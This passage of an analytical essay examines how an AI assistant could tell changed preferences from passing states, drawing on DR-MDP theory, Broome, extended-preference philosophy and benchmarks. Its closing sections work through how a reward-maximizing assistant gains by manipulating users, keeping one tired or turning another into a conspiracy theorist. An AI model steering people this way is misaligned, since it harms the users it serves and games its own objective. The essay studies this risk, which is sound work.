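In Dietrich and List's model, Alice might construct a preference in response to a question, because the question itself can influence which properties motivate her. If the assistant asks what she could eat quickly, she gives more weight to convenience, whereas a question about what would do her good makes her consider her health. Dietrich and List note that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed, in their work on framing, that the description of an option can affect a person's attitude to it. Whichever question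 she is asked, Alice sincerely wants the dish she names, but she didn't retrieve that preference from memory, and a different question might have produced a different one. The participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues who changed their answers to identical kidney cases may also have worked out an answer afresh each time instead of misreporting a settled one.

People can't construct everything on the spot, though. Alice draws on her dislike of olives, her memory of the last burger and her concern for her health, which last from one evening to the next and can change. A fifty-year devotion to Venice isn't made up on the spot either. The view is most convincing for close calls and unfamiliar options, which fits the finding in *Constructive Alignment* about weak preferences. Choosing between a salad and a burger on a tired evening could easily be a close call. If it was, Alice had no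 existing ranking of the two to keep or change, and she made one when she had to order.

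## Whether putting the change into the state settles the matter

Anyone who wants to keep a fixed reward function can answer all of these cases by counting whatever changed in Alice as part of the state. Her concern for health, her later indifference and even the question she has just heard become facts about the situation, like the weather, and one function R gives a number for every combination. If that is right, the two readings are two ways of writing the same thing.

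As notation this always works. But an assistant that adopts it still won't know whether to place Alice's order.

### One function for every Alice

The dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, makes the reply precise enough to test. Carroll and colleagues define it by five parts:

- a set of states x
- a set of cognitive states θ that the person can be in
- a set of actions a, which are now the assistant's actions
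- a transition function T(x′, θ′ | x, θ, a), the probability that the next state and cognitive state will be x′ and θ′
- a family of reward functions R_θ(x, a), one for each θ

(In the full definition, rewards can also depend on the next state, which makes no difference here.) Since θ′ appears in the transition function, the assistant's actions can change Alice as well as her surroundings. Each R_θ assigns rewards to actions at all times, including when the person has a different θ. For example, the reward function Alice had last year also applies to the burger she is about to eat now.

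Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If the old Alice and the new Alice both rank salad first, and differ only in how strongly they prefer it, the assistant can serve salad and ignore the change. If one would always choose salad and the other always fast food, no policy is best for both.

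Now put θ into the state. The single reward function is

R((x, θ), a) = R_θ(x, a)

and its total over time is

R((x₀, θ₀), a₀) + R((x₁, θ₁), a₁) + … = R_θ₀(x₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(x₁, a₁) + …

On the right, Alice's reward function at each moment scores the action taken then. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward, and it is one of several they list. The initial-reward objective uses R_θ₀ throughout, and the final-reward objective uses the reward function she ends up with.

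These objectives can disagree about a single dinner. Take the invented numbers from before, where the original Alice rates salad 5 and fast food 2, and the new Alice rates them 3 and 4. She eats a salad, her preferences change for reasons unconnected with the assistant, and then she orders again:

| Objective | Salad, then salad | Salad, then fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
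| Initial reward | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Final reward | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

Anyone who puts θ into the state and then adds up the rewards in the usual way has decided that the new Alice gets her burger. That may be the right decision, but it looks like a mere change of notation, and nobody has argued for it. The dispute involves two cognitive states, the one Alice is in when she eats and the one from which she or anyone else rates the meal. The choice is hard to see because R((x, θ), a) has only one place for θ, so the formula uses the same θ for both.

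### A fixed function for any objective

A defender of fixed reward functions could answer that real-time reward was only the simplest choice, and that a richer state would allow others. Carroll and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 2. For any objective that assigns a score U to a whole history (the full sequence of states, cognitive states and actions), there is an ordinary Markov decision process, with one fixed reward function, in which exactly the same policies are best.

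The proof includes the full history so far in the state at each step. It sets the reward to zero at every step except the last, where the reward is U of the completed history. Each history then has the same total value as under the original objective, so the best policies are the same. Often the state can contain much less than the full history. For initial reward, adding θ₀ is enough.

One fixed reward function describes an assistant that holds Alice to her first instruction forever, and another describes an assistant that always obeys her latest request. A third could describe an assistant that obeys her first instruction on weekdays. Since fixed functions can describe all three assistants, the existence of such a function is no reason to prefer any of them.

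The theorem also doesn't show that Alice had stable preferences all along. The fixed function it produces is the assistant's objective, which reflects whatever the person who chose U decided about her earlier and later wishes. Alice might also have a "true" reward function of her own that expresses what she would want an assistant to do across all her changes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one exists and expect that, if it does, nobody will be able to determine it in practice.

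A more recent paper, *Constructive Alignment*, finds the same gap. It puts preferences into the state, with a separate entry for beliefs, and finds that alignment is still underdetermined until someone assumes which of the evolving preferences should count. Its proposal adds explicit constraints, such as a limit on how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences.

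### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues use two stories with identical mathematics to argue that a programmer could not determine which objective is right from the numbers alone, even after examining them carefully.

In the first case, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step. Ordinary Bob never wants to be shown the theories, even if he later comes to believe them. When he is a believer, he wants to be shown them always, even if he later stops believing.

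In the second, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but when she is energized, she wants them in both states, even though she knows she won't welcome them when she is tired.

| Who is rating | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows the theories, or nudges |
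|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob, or tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer, or energized Diana | −100 | 100 |

Both cases are normatively ambiguous, because the top row favors doing nothing every time and the bottom row favors acting every time. Most people will agree with the top row for Bob. Many will agree with the bottom row for Diana because they think the energized Diana is closer to the person she wants to be, although Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her may be paternalistic. Suppose both verdicts are correct. Then no rule based only on the states, transitions and rewards can get both cases right, because these are the same in both. Maximizing real-time reward, for instance, means acting in both cases whenever there are more than two steps.

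An obvious objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts. A complete model would include that Bob has come to believe falsehoods and that Diana has got off the couch, so the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues answer that in practice nobody can list everything morally relevant and get people to express it as rewards, so a learning system could easily end up with the same rewards for both. A programmer can write separate objectives for Bob and Diana, but a social media feed affects its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, and no one can write a rule in advance for each.

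The objection is still partly right. An objective that took false beliefs into account could treat Bob and Diana differently, so the example doesn't show that every general objective must fail. But adding "Bob's new beliefs are false" to the state only makes the fact available. Somebody still has to decide how much it counts against what the new Bob wants. By Theorem 2, a fixed reward function can express any answer, including that it doesn't count at all.

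### Causes and objects of preference

There is a further problem with treating θ like any other part of the state, and economists ran into it long before anyone was designing assistants. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, imagines a person whose taste for comfort c over excitement e grows with age t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Suppose that this person has more comfort than excitement. Then U rises with every birthday. It doesn't follow that they like getting older. Age is a cause of their preferences here, and the formula contains no information about whether they have any preference about age. Dividing it by t/100 gives

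V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

which ranks combinations of comfort and excitement exactly as before at every age. Yet V falls with age as long as e is greater than 1. Broome uses the semicolon to keep the two kinds of variable apart. What stands before it is what the person compares, and what stands after it determines how they compare.

Nobody would make this mistake about birthdays, but Broome found it in a published theory of endogenous preferences, meaning preferences that a person's own past consumption shapes. The economist Menahem Yaari had modeled addiction by letting earlier drinking increase the later taste for whisky. In Broome's simplified version, a woman consumes whisky w and bread b on two occasions, and on the second her utility is

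U₂ = w₁w₂ + b₂

The more she drank the first time, the more bread she will give up for a glass the second time. Yaari assumed that a change is good for her if it raises one of her utility functions and lowers none of the others. Say that she has two glasses and three slices on the second occasion. If she had one glass on the first, U₂ is 5, and if she had four, it is 11. The early drinking seems to have done her good. But the same second-occasion preferences also fit

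U₂′ = w₂ + b₂/w₁

In both formulas a second-occasion glass is worth w₁ slices of bread to her. By the second formula, though, going from one early glass to four lowers her utility from 5 to 2.75. Her later preferences can't show whether the early drinking was good for her, because they may not be about the early drinking at all. (Yaari avoided the error in a later paper.)

Summing real-time rewards can lead to the same error whenever the assistant can affect θ. Suppose that eating one burger tonight would change Alice's ratings from 5 for salad and 2 for fast food to 14 and 11. Each rating rises by 9, so her preferences stay the same, and both the original and the changed Alice want salad tonight and tomorrow. But two salads score 5 + 5 = 10, while a burger followed by a salad scores 2 + 14 = 16, so maximizing the sum means recommending a burger that neither Alice wants. Carroll and colleagues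 also note that maximizing real-time reward can rule out a policy that ranks first under every one of a person's reward functions.

The sum would make sense if the numbers were honest measurements on a common scale, so that nobody could add 9 at will, but that scale can't come from each Alice's ranking of dinners. Asking the people concerned to set it may not help. If ordinary Bob can lower his −100 until the conspiracy theories are no longer worth showing, Bob the believer can raise his 100 in return, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no end.

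Broome doesn't claim that a cause of preference can never also be an object of it. Hunger causes Alice to want lunch, and she would also rather not be hungry. So she can compare being hungry and fed with being full and unfed, and a single function R(x, a) can represent her comparison. Moving θ in front of the semicolon is therefore legitimate if Alice has preferences about θ and the numbers in the formula come from those preferences. It is an error if the numbers come only from what she wants for dinner in each condition.

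### Preferences about being someone else

Economists use the term "extended preferences" for preferences over a person's characteristics as well as their circumstances. John Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow hoped to use them to compare how well off different people are. Someone who prefers being a contented farmer with a farmer's tastes to being a miserable duke with a duke's tastes has in effect compared two lives. Harsanyi also thought that everyone would make the same comparisons. He argued that if two people seem to disagree, something caused the disagreement, and they will rank the lives alike once that cause is included in the description of the lives. This is the proposal to put θ into the state, applied to different people.

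Broome replies that describing a cause doesn't free anybody from its influence. He prefers the life of an academic with an academic's values to that of a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values. He knows that as a financial adviser he wouldn't care about contributing to knowledge, but he ranks the lives this way because he cares about it now. A financial adviser, given the same complete descriptions, would probably rank them the other way.

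*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) defends the idea that Makena could prefer being Laurence and eating fish, even though she can't be Laurence, by comparing such preferences with beliefs about oneself. The philosopher John Perry described noticing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar before realizing that he was the one doing it. He already knew about the scene, and then he learned his own place in it. Greaves and Lederman represent such a belief with pairs (w, i), where w is a complete way the world could be and i is the individual whose position one occupies in it. Preferences can rank the same pairs. Makena doesn't have to be unsure who she is, because people can prefer things they know to be false, as a sick person prefers to be well.

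Their defense is limited to coherence. Like Broome, they reject the claim that everyone shares the same extended preferences, and they add the case of Olga, who values scholarship and thinks little of what bankers care about. She may prefer that, if she ever had a banker's desires, they go unsatisfied. Alice's original instruction has the same form, since she directed it at her own later wishes.

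Greaves and Lederman mention that a working theory of extended preferences could also compare one person's earlier and later selves, which would greatly help Alice's assistant. They think the theory fails. If people's extended preferences can conflict, as Olga's do with a banker's, a standard built from them will sometimes override what a person wants for her own life. We can avoid this by requiring the standard to respect each person's wishes about her own life and requiring everyone's rational preferences to follow the standard, but then most pairs of lives cannot be compared. The remaining option is to assume that rational and fully informed people would all agree. On that assumption, what Robert would rationally prefer can depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he does not care about her.

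### When the reply succeeds

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, separates harmless changes from troublesome ones. A person's limited preferences rank situations while holding her tastes and values fixed. Her extended preferences also rank having one set of tastes and values rather than another. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist, who judges everything by the pleasure it gives her, planning a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant. Before the day comes, her taste shifts from fish to steak. This changes her limited preferences but not her extended ones, because both before and after the shift she would agree that a fish lover should have fish and a steak lover steak. Her taste can be treated as part of the state without losing anything, and whoever books the restaurant should change the reservation.

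Paul is a harder case. He is a struggling artist, committed to art, who could become a successful banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve scores each life from 0 to 1 by the gambles Paul would accept between the best and the worst life he can imagine:

| | Struggling artist with an artist's values | Successful banker with a banker's values |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by Paul the artist | 0.8 | 0.3 |
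| Rated by Paul the banker | (not given) | 1 |

If we score each life by the values Paul would have while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. Voorhoeve objects that this ignores the artist's interest in what he becomes. People committed to art, a cause or a friend usually want to stay committed, but by this standard whatever helps Paul stay an artist is worth less to him than whatever would make him an easily satisfied banker. Scoring both lives by the artist's values has the opposite fault, because turning Paul back into an artist would count as a benefit even once he is a banker who thinks his life couldn't be better.

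One possible compromise, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is to choose by a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites this proposal and notes that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives future ones no weight. Voorhoeve considers a version that weights each set of values by how long Paul holds it. Under that version, after thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, Paul would still count as better off for attending evening classes in art appreciation, even if he saw no point in them. Voorhoeve concludes that no measure based on satisfying preferences fully respects a person's own view of their welfare. He suggests a list of widely valued goods instead, including whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have.

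The hedonist and Paul show that putting a change into the state settles what to do when the person, whichever condition they are in, gives the same ratings to what should happen in each condition. Most hunger meets this test, as does Parfit's wish to swim, but a temporary craving may not. If Alice, when calm, wants to be refused a meal when she is stressed, but wants to be served once she is stressed, her preferences conflict over the same meal on the same evening, even if the stress lasts only a week. Schelling had the same kind of conflict on his cold nights, and it recurred every time he went to bed.

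Two models can therefore fit everything Alice ever orders and still support different advice. Suppose she takes a demanding job and eats fast food every night from then on. In one model, she is permanently stressed, would rather be rested, and has always thought she should have an easy dinner when tired and a salad when rested. In the other, the job has changed how much she cares about her health, and she is glad of the change. Either way, the assistant may have reason to order tonight's burger. But if it could find her a quieter job that would lead her to eat salads again, the first Alice would welcome the help, while the second would object that it was trying to turn her back into someone she no longer wants to be.

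## Whether observation can tell the two apart

Alice's assistant can't tell from her dinner orders alone whether she is under stress or has changed her mind, no matter how many orders it sees. This is because both explanations can give exactly the same probability to any series of orders.

### Why more dinners don't help

Suppose Alice usually picks the dish she rates higher, but not always. Economists often describe such a person with the logit rule:

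P(salad) = e^R(salad) / (e^R(salad) + e^R(fast food))

In the invented table, she first rates salad 5 and fast food 2, so she orders salad 95% of the time. After the change, she rates them 3 and 4 and orders salad 27% of the time.

Let z be the condition she is in, which the assistant can't see. Each day there is some chance that z switches from the first condition to the second, or back. To get the probability of a series of orders a₁, a₂, …, we add up the following product over every possible sequence of conditions z₁, z₂, …:

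P(z₁) P(a₁ | z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) P(a₂ | z₂) × …

Under the stable-preference reading, z is a hidden state such as stress, and her choices follow from R(z, a). Under the changed-preference reading, z marks which reward function she has, and her choices follow from R_z(a). The numbers are the same, so every series of orders is equally likely under both. After ten thousand dinners, the assistant could estimate both salad rates and how often Alice switches. Its odds on whether z is stress would be where they started. (Her orders also don't reveal how well off each condition leaves her, since adding 10 to both ratings changes no probability.)

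The assistant could choose between the two explanations by assuming that stress lasts for weeks and changes of values last for years. That assumption will often be right, but it fails if Alice's job exhausts her for ten years or if a vegetarian's conviction lasts only a month.

If the assistant can see the stress, it can predict her orders better. Say a sleep tracker shows that burgers follow bad nights. The assistant could still describe this either as one reward function that takes sleep into account or as a reward function that changes with sleep. The choice of description is harmless if tired Alice and rested Alice agree about what each of them should eat. So the assistant should try to find out whether they agree, and whether she would go back to ordering salads if she slept better.

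### People who choose badly

The logit rule assumes that Alice leans toward what she rates higher. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is. They split behavior into a reward function and a planning algorithm, which turns what the person wants into what she does. They prove that behavior doesn't determine a unique pair. Alice's order, for instance, fits all of these:

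| What Alice wants tonight | How she chooses | What she orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food | She picks what she wants | Fast food |
| Salad | When tired, she gives in to temptation | Fast food |
| Neither in particular | She repeats her last order | Fast food |

Watching a person in more environments reduces some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't help distinguish changed values from fixed values in a changing state, because a different account of how she chooses can always explain the new behavior.

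Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer with a reasonable preference for simpler pairs can't distinguish the true pair from others that lead to high regret, meaning that someone who acted on them would serve the person far worse than they could have. The observer also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, and can't get these from observation alone.

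A real assistant can start with assumptions, such as the reasonable one that tired people are worse at resisting temptation. But tonight's order counts as a lapse only under that assumption. Someone who assumes instead that tired people know what they need will see a sensible dinner, and observing more of Alice's meals won't settle the disagreement.

### People who are still finding out what they like

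A person's behavior can also shift for months while her reward function stays fixed and her reasoning is sound, because she is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before deciding that they like thrillers best. In the paper's model, the learner sees the reward of each action and improves over time, while a predictor sees only the actions and tries to work out the reward function. How much of the reward function the predictor can recover depends on how the learner learns.

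A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks toward zero. The predictor can find such a learner's favorite action by guessing that it is whatever she did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total shortfall from acting on these guesses exceeds the learner's own by at most 1.

But the predictor can't learn how she feels about everything else. A diner who orders salad every night from a menu of four dishes might have ratings of (1, 0, 0, 0), or she might like all the dishes equally, with ratings of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Always ordering salad is optimal in both cases. The predictor's safest guess is halfway between the two, which is off by a straight-line distance of about 0.43 every night, and seeing her order more salads won't reduce that error. An assistant with only this record has no basis for choosing another dish for her if the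 salad runs out.

The other kind of learner follows the logit rule, in which a parameter β sets how reliably she picks the option she thinks is better. Her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. How often she picks the option she rates lower indicates how far apart her ratings are. If she orders salad 73% of the time and fast food 27%, and β is 1, the gap between her ratings is log(73/27), or about 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a predictor who applies this calculation to her past frequencies gets close to the full reward function over time, if she has tried every option at least once.

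But the predictor has to know β. If β is 2, the same orders imply a gap of only 0.5. The proofs also assume that the true reward function never changes. Suppose Alice orders salad 27% of the time for a hundred nights and then, after a real change of values, 95% of the time for another hundred. The method pools these into 61% and infers that she rates salad higher by about 0.45. She never did, because the real gap was −1 before the change and 3 after it. It would be better to discard the early nights, but a predictor would do the same for a learner, so discarding them doesn't show whether Alice learned something or her values changed.

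### Evidence from outside the order history

The best-known test is to wait. Suppose Alice's deadline passes and she sleeps well again. She should now choose salad 95% of the time if stress explained her earlier orders, and 27% of the time if her values have changed. One salad is about 3.5 times as likely if stress was the cause, and two in a row are about 12.5 times as likely. One burger is about 15 times as likely if her values have changed.

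Waiting doesn't work if the condition never ends, as with the ten-year job. A state can also have effects that outlast it. After a month of deliveries, Alice may be out of practice at cooking, so a salad takes her more effort, just as a novice has to put in more to get the same enjoyment from music in Stigler and Becker's theory. She might then keep ordering burgers even though her values haven't changed. If she goes back to salads instead, her values might still have changed and then changed back around the time of the deadline. The assistant can also ruin the test, for example by refusing to order burgers, because Alice may well then eat salad next week whatever she wants.

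The assistant can also look for a cause. Her calendar and sleep tracker can confirm that the week was terrible, but not whether it changed her values or only her state. People sometimes reconsider their lives in terrible weeks, and the same bereavement can ruin someone's sleep for a month and end their interest in a career for good.

Li and colleagues' 13-week study of 160 people for *HorizonBench* shows how hard it is to attribute a change to an event. Of the 470 planned events that happened or were under way, 17.5% were followed by a large shift in preferences, defined as a move of at least three points. The share rises to 45.7% if the threshold is two points and falls to 6.6% if it is four.

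More importantly, the calculation leaves out events that participants delayed or cancelled, so it has no comparison group. Some people's ratings would have changed over two weeks without any event. The 17.5% is the rate of large shifts after events, and the events may have caused only some of those shifts. Participants reported their cancellations, so a researcher could make a rough comparison with the same data. The sample is also unusual, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

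The assistant could also ask Alice, while she is in one condition, to make a choice for another. In the middle of her bad week, for example, it could ask her to choose a dinner for a quiet evening next month. If she picks salad, her view of ordinary evenings hasn't changed. This lets the assistant test whether her values have changed without waiting for the week to end.

However, it relies on her ability to imagine being rested, and research on misprediction suggests that people's forecasts lean toward how they feel now. In Krügel and Uhl's formula, α is the weight of the present feeling in the forecast. Alice's calm ratings would be 5 for salad and 2 for fast food, but when stressed she forecasts 5 − 2α for salad and 2 + 2α for fast food. If α is below 0.75, she still picks salad. Above that, she picks a burger for next month even though she will want a salad when the evening comes, and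 the assistant wrongly concludes that her values have changed. Li and colleagues had participants forecast their own later ratings at every survey, so their data could help show how large this error is for everyday preferences.

Finally, the assistant can see what Alice endorses later. If she says after a quiet month that she is glad it ordered the burger, her remark fits stress as well as it fits a change of values. If stress was the cause, her fixed reward function ranked fast food first for a week like that one, and she may still agree that the burger was the right dinner at the time. It would be stronger evidence of a change of values if she endorsed burgers for ordinary weeks too.

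Even that only shows what she values now. She may not have valued the same thing on the night in question, because people can talk themselves into a preference afterwards to make sense of what they did. And when the change produced the approval, as with Bob the conspiracy theorist, the approval confirms that the person's values changed but not that the change was good. Both kinds of judgment also require the assistant to ask Alice a question, and asking can influence her answer.

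### Fatigue or reflection

Keswani and colleagues encountered the identification problem with real people in their kidney study. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, who could differ in eight respects, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of children who depended on them, and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and these 404 changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20% of the time.

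To see whether people's reasoning had changed too, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then split participants at the median in two ways, by how stable their answers were and by how stable their fitted models were:

| | Fitted model stable | Fitted model unstable |
|---|---|---|
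| Answers stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers unstable | 55 people | 153 people |

Over the sessions, the people with stable answers tended to rely more on the features that mattered most to them and less on the rest. The 55 people with unstable answers and stable models kept weighing many features in much the same way but still gave different answers to the same pair. Among the 153, the weights changed a lot from session to session.

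The evidence for that last pattern is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the shift in these people's weights, but their measure adds up all the changes so far, so it can only grow. Sixty answers are also few for estimating eight weights, so some of the movement must be estimation error.

The simplifiers are the most interesting group for Alice's assistant. They may have tired of the task and begun to skip details, or they may have worked out, after dozens of cases, what they thought mattered. Keswani and colleagues would have an AI ignore the effects of fatigue but adopt a simplification that came from reflection. However, the answers look the same in both cases, even with up to 300 per person. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't provide enough information to tell the two apart, and that researchers also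 need to collect people's reasons.

A follow-up could apply the tests above by bringing the participants back a month later, well rested. If they went back to weighing everything, fatigue would be the better explanation, although they might also have forgotten what they had worked out.

### What people write in different places

Another approach is to observe many people in several situations and estimate how much of the variation comes from differences between people, without diagnosing any individual. Harry and colleagues' Reddit study scored each post on 26 psychological scales and attributed about 27% of the variance to such differences.

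The study by Harry and colleagues measures the values people express, so it does not show that most of what a person values depends on where they are. Its scores come from GPT-4o, which filled in psychological questionnaires as if it had written the post. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles capture how users present themselves. A person can express different values in different places without any of them changing. Someone who cares about both security and loyalty will sound concerned with security when asking a finance forum about pensions, and with loyalty in a forum about relationships.

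The figure of 0.27 is also in doubt. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) reanalyzed the same posts and corrected for the noise from having only three posts per person. For the five personality traits it examined, the share between people fell to about 0.013.

A short calculation shows how the original estimate could come out so much higher. Suppose the users don't differ at all, and the scores of individual posts vary randomly with a variance of 1. Averages of three posts will still vary, with a variance of 1/3. An analyst who takes this for a difference between people gets a share of

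(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

The original estimates for the 26 scales all lay between 0.25 and 0.31. Harry and colleagues saw this consistency as evidence against noise, but scales that measure almost nothing stable would be just as consistent. (They did warn that their method inflates the differences between people.)

Even after the correction, the remaining 99% mixes states with measurement error, so it doesn't show that 99% of personality depends on the situation. The error may be large. Harry and colleagues used two methods of analyzing the text, and their scores for the same trait in the same posts had an average correlation of only 0.06. The two methods' overall profiles of a post agreed much better, at 0.71, though this could be partly because some scales run high or low for everyone. To separate states from error, researchers would need several posts by the same person in the same situation,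 and this dataset has only one post per person in each situation.

### What the benchmarks test

Grading an assistant on this task requires knowing the right answer. Li and colleagues point out that it can't be determined from real conversations, because the same history can fit several different sequences of user states. For *HorizonBench*, they therefore had a generator first choose each simulated user's preferences and the life events that changed them, then write the conversations.

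This gives every question a correct answer by stipulation, but a real person who becomes a chief executive might go on enjoying Socratic discussion. As a check, three annotators read 60 of the life events and guessed the user's new preference from five options. The majority picked the intended one in 86.7% of cases, and all three did in 70%, so the events usually point to the intended answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score in the main test, 52.8%, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the models also had to find the evidence in months of conversation.

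The separate test of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon removes most of that search. It uses 200 questions about preferences that had changed:

| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

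Cutting the history to about a twentieth of its length didn't help, so the models weren't merely failing to find the right passage. Li and colleagues also tested an irrelevant sentence, about clearing out an email inbox, as a control for the sentence stating the change. It didn't help GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 4.6 points. That rise could be chance, but Gemini's 11-point rise with the stated change may overstate how much learning about the change helped. The models scored lowest with the notes, even though they were instructed to record any preference that had changed and why.

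These results measure failure to update. *HorizonBench* does not test the opposite error, in which an assistant takes a passing state for a change of values. In its generator, a preference stays the same until a life event replaces it, so nobody has a bad week and then returns to normal. Its closest test is 1,761 questions about preferences that never changed, where a model that updates too eagerly would lose points. The 25 models averaged 27.9% on these, compared with 25.1% on changed preferences. But the questions don't involve a temporary departure from a preference, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a model mistook a passing state for a lasting change.

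Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, come somewhat closer. They built 2,400 histories of simulated users whose opinions on health, politics, personal values and products develop over 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user meets new evidence and revises an opinion. In others there is no new evidence, and the assistant should not change its estimate of the user's opinion. They tested seven models, all now old, and report a tradeoff between tracking real revisions and resisting drift. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for tracking and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81.

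There are reasons to doubt this tradeoff. Among the other five models, the ones that did better on one score also did better on the other. The drift score is also odd, because it deducts points when the model's estimate moves in the same direction as the user's opinion. If the user's opinion didn't move, the model gets a perfect score no matter how far its estimate moved. If the opinion moved slightly, a model that followed it correctly gets a worse score than one that went the wrong way.

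A simpler measure in the same paper avoids the problem. It is the share of sessions with evidence in which the model's estimate moved noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.42, so both updated more often with evidence than without it. Myakala and colleagues report only the difference, so readers can't tell how often each model updated without evidence. Sessions without new evidence also differ from sessions in which an exhausted user asks for something out of character.

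Memory systems can make the problem worse by discarding evidence that an assistant will need later. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that overwriting old entries erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one the user has only withdrawn. It proposes storing each belief about the user with its evidence, scope and status. An assistant could then limit "Alice wants fast food" to the week of her deadline and revise it afterward. *DynamicMem* (2026) tested five memory systems on simulated users over 15 months, and none managed to both keep the facts that stayed true and replace those that changed. Whatever helped a system keep stable facts tended to stop it from updating changed ones.

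Some systems tell the model to ignore passing states. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, uses a prompt that forbids storing the user's momentary emotions, transient states and one-off requests. This rule is sensible if the model can recognize a transient state. To test that ability, a benchmark would need pairs of histories that are identical up to the night of Alice's order. In one, she returns to salads after the deadline passes, and in the other she never does. The two histories would be indistinguishable that night, so the benchmark would have to grade the model's confidence, and then how quickly it identified the right history over the following weeks.

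## How an assistant can gain by steering the person

An assistant that studies Alice to serve her also affects her. It decides what to suggest, when to remind her and what to leave out, and any of these choices can change how tired she is tomorrow or how much she cares about her health. If it aims to maximize her satisfaction, it can sometimes do better by changing Alice than by giving her what she wants.

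### Steering the state

This can happen even if Alice's preferences never change. Suppose one fixed reward function gives her dinners these values:

| | Cooking | Takeaway |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 5 | 3 |
| Tired | 1 | 4 |

She gets 5 when she is rested and cooks, and 4 when she is tired and orders takeaway. An assistant that maximizes the total therefore gains by keeping her rested, so it might stop suggesting new episodes after eleven at night.

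Adding 3 to both numbers in the tired row makes cooking worth 4 and takeaway 7. Tired Alice still prefers takeaway by 3 points, so she orders it as often as before. But a tired evening is now worth 7 and a rested one only 5. The same assistant now does better when she is tired, so it has a reason to suggest that she watch another episode at midnight.

Alice's choices of dinner within each state can't show which version is right. A program that learns from them still has to output numbers, and a harmless-looking convention can determine which version it outputs. If the programmer centers each row on zero, the rested row becomes 1 and −1 and the tired row becomes −1.5 and 1.5. The best tired evening then scores higher than the best rested one, only because Alice has a stronger opinion about dinner when she is tired.

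Her choices between states give some evidence about the constant added to the tired row. Suppose she can watch a late film, which is worth 0.5 to her, and be tired tomorrow. Ignoring discounting, under the original numbers going to bed is worth 5 and staying up is worth 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, so she goes to bed. With 3 added to the tired row, staying up is worth 7.5, so she watches the film. If she goes to bed, the constant must be below 0.5.

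That inference assumes she was thinking about dinner. She may have gone to bed because she has to drive in the morning, or stayed up because she gives tonight extra weight or misjudges how tomorrow will feel. Asking her to rate both kinds of evening doesn't solve this, because tired Alice and rested Alice may use the scale differently. Carroll and colleagues add that it is disputed whether adding up a person's evaluations over time is the right way to combine them.

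### Steering the preferences

An assistant that can change what a person wants can gain in the same way. Suppose an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under real-time reward, Bob scores the first theory at −100 because he isn't yet a believer. Once he is, he scores each later theory at 100. The assistant gets 10 each time it does nothing.

| Number of steps | Theories at every step | Nothing at every step |
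|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Over H steps, the theories yield 100(H − 2) and inaction yields 10H, so turning Bob into a believer yields more from three steps on. If ordinary Bob objected more strongly and rated the first theory at −1,000, the theories would still yield more, but only from 13 steps on. Discounting the future doesn't protect him much either. With no fixed end, the assistant would still choose the theories if it counted each step at only 0.6 times the one before.

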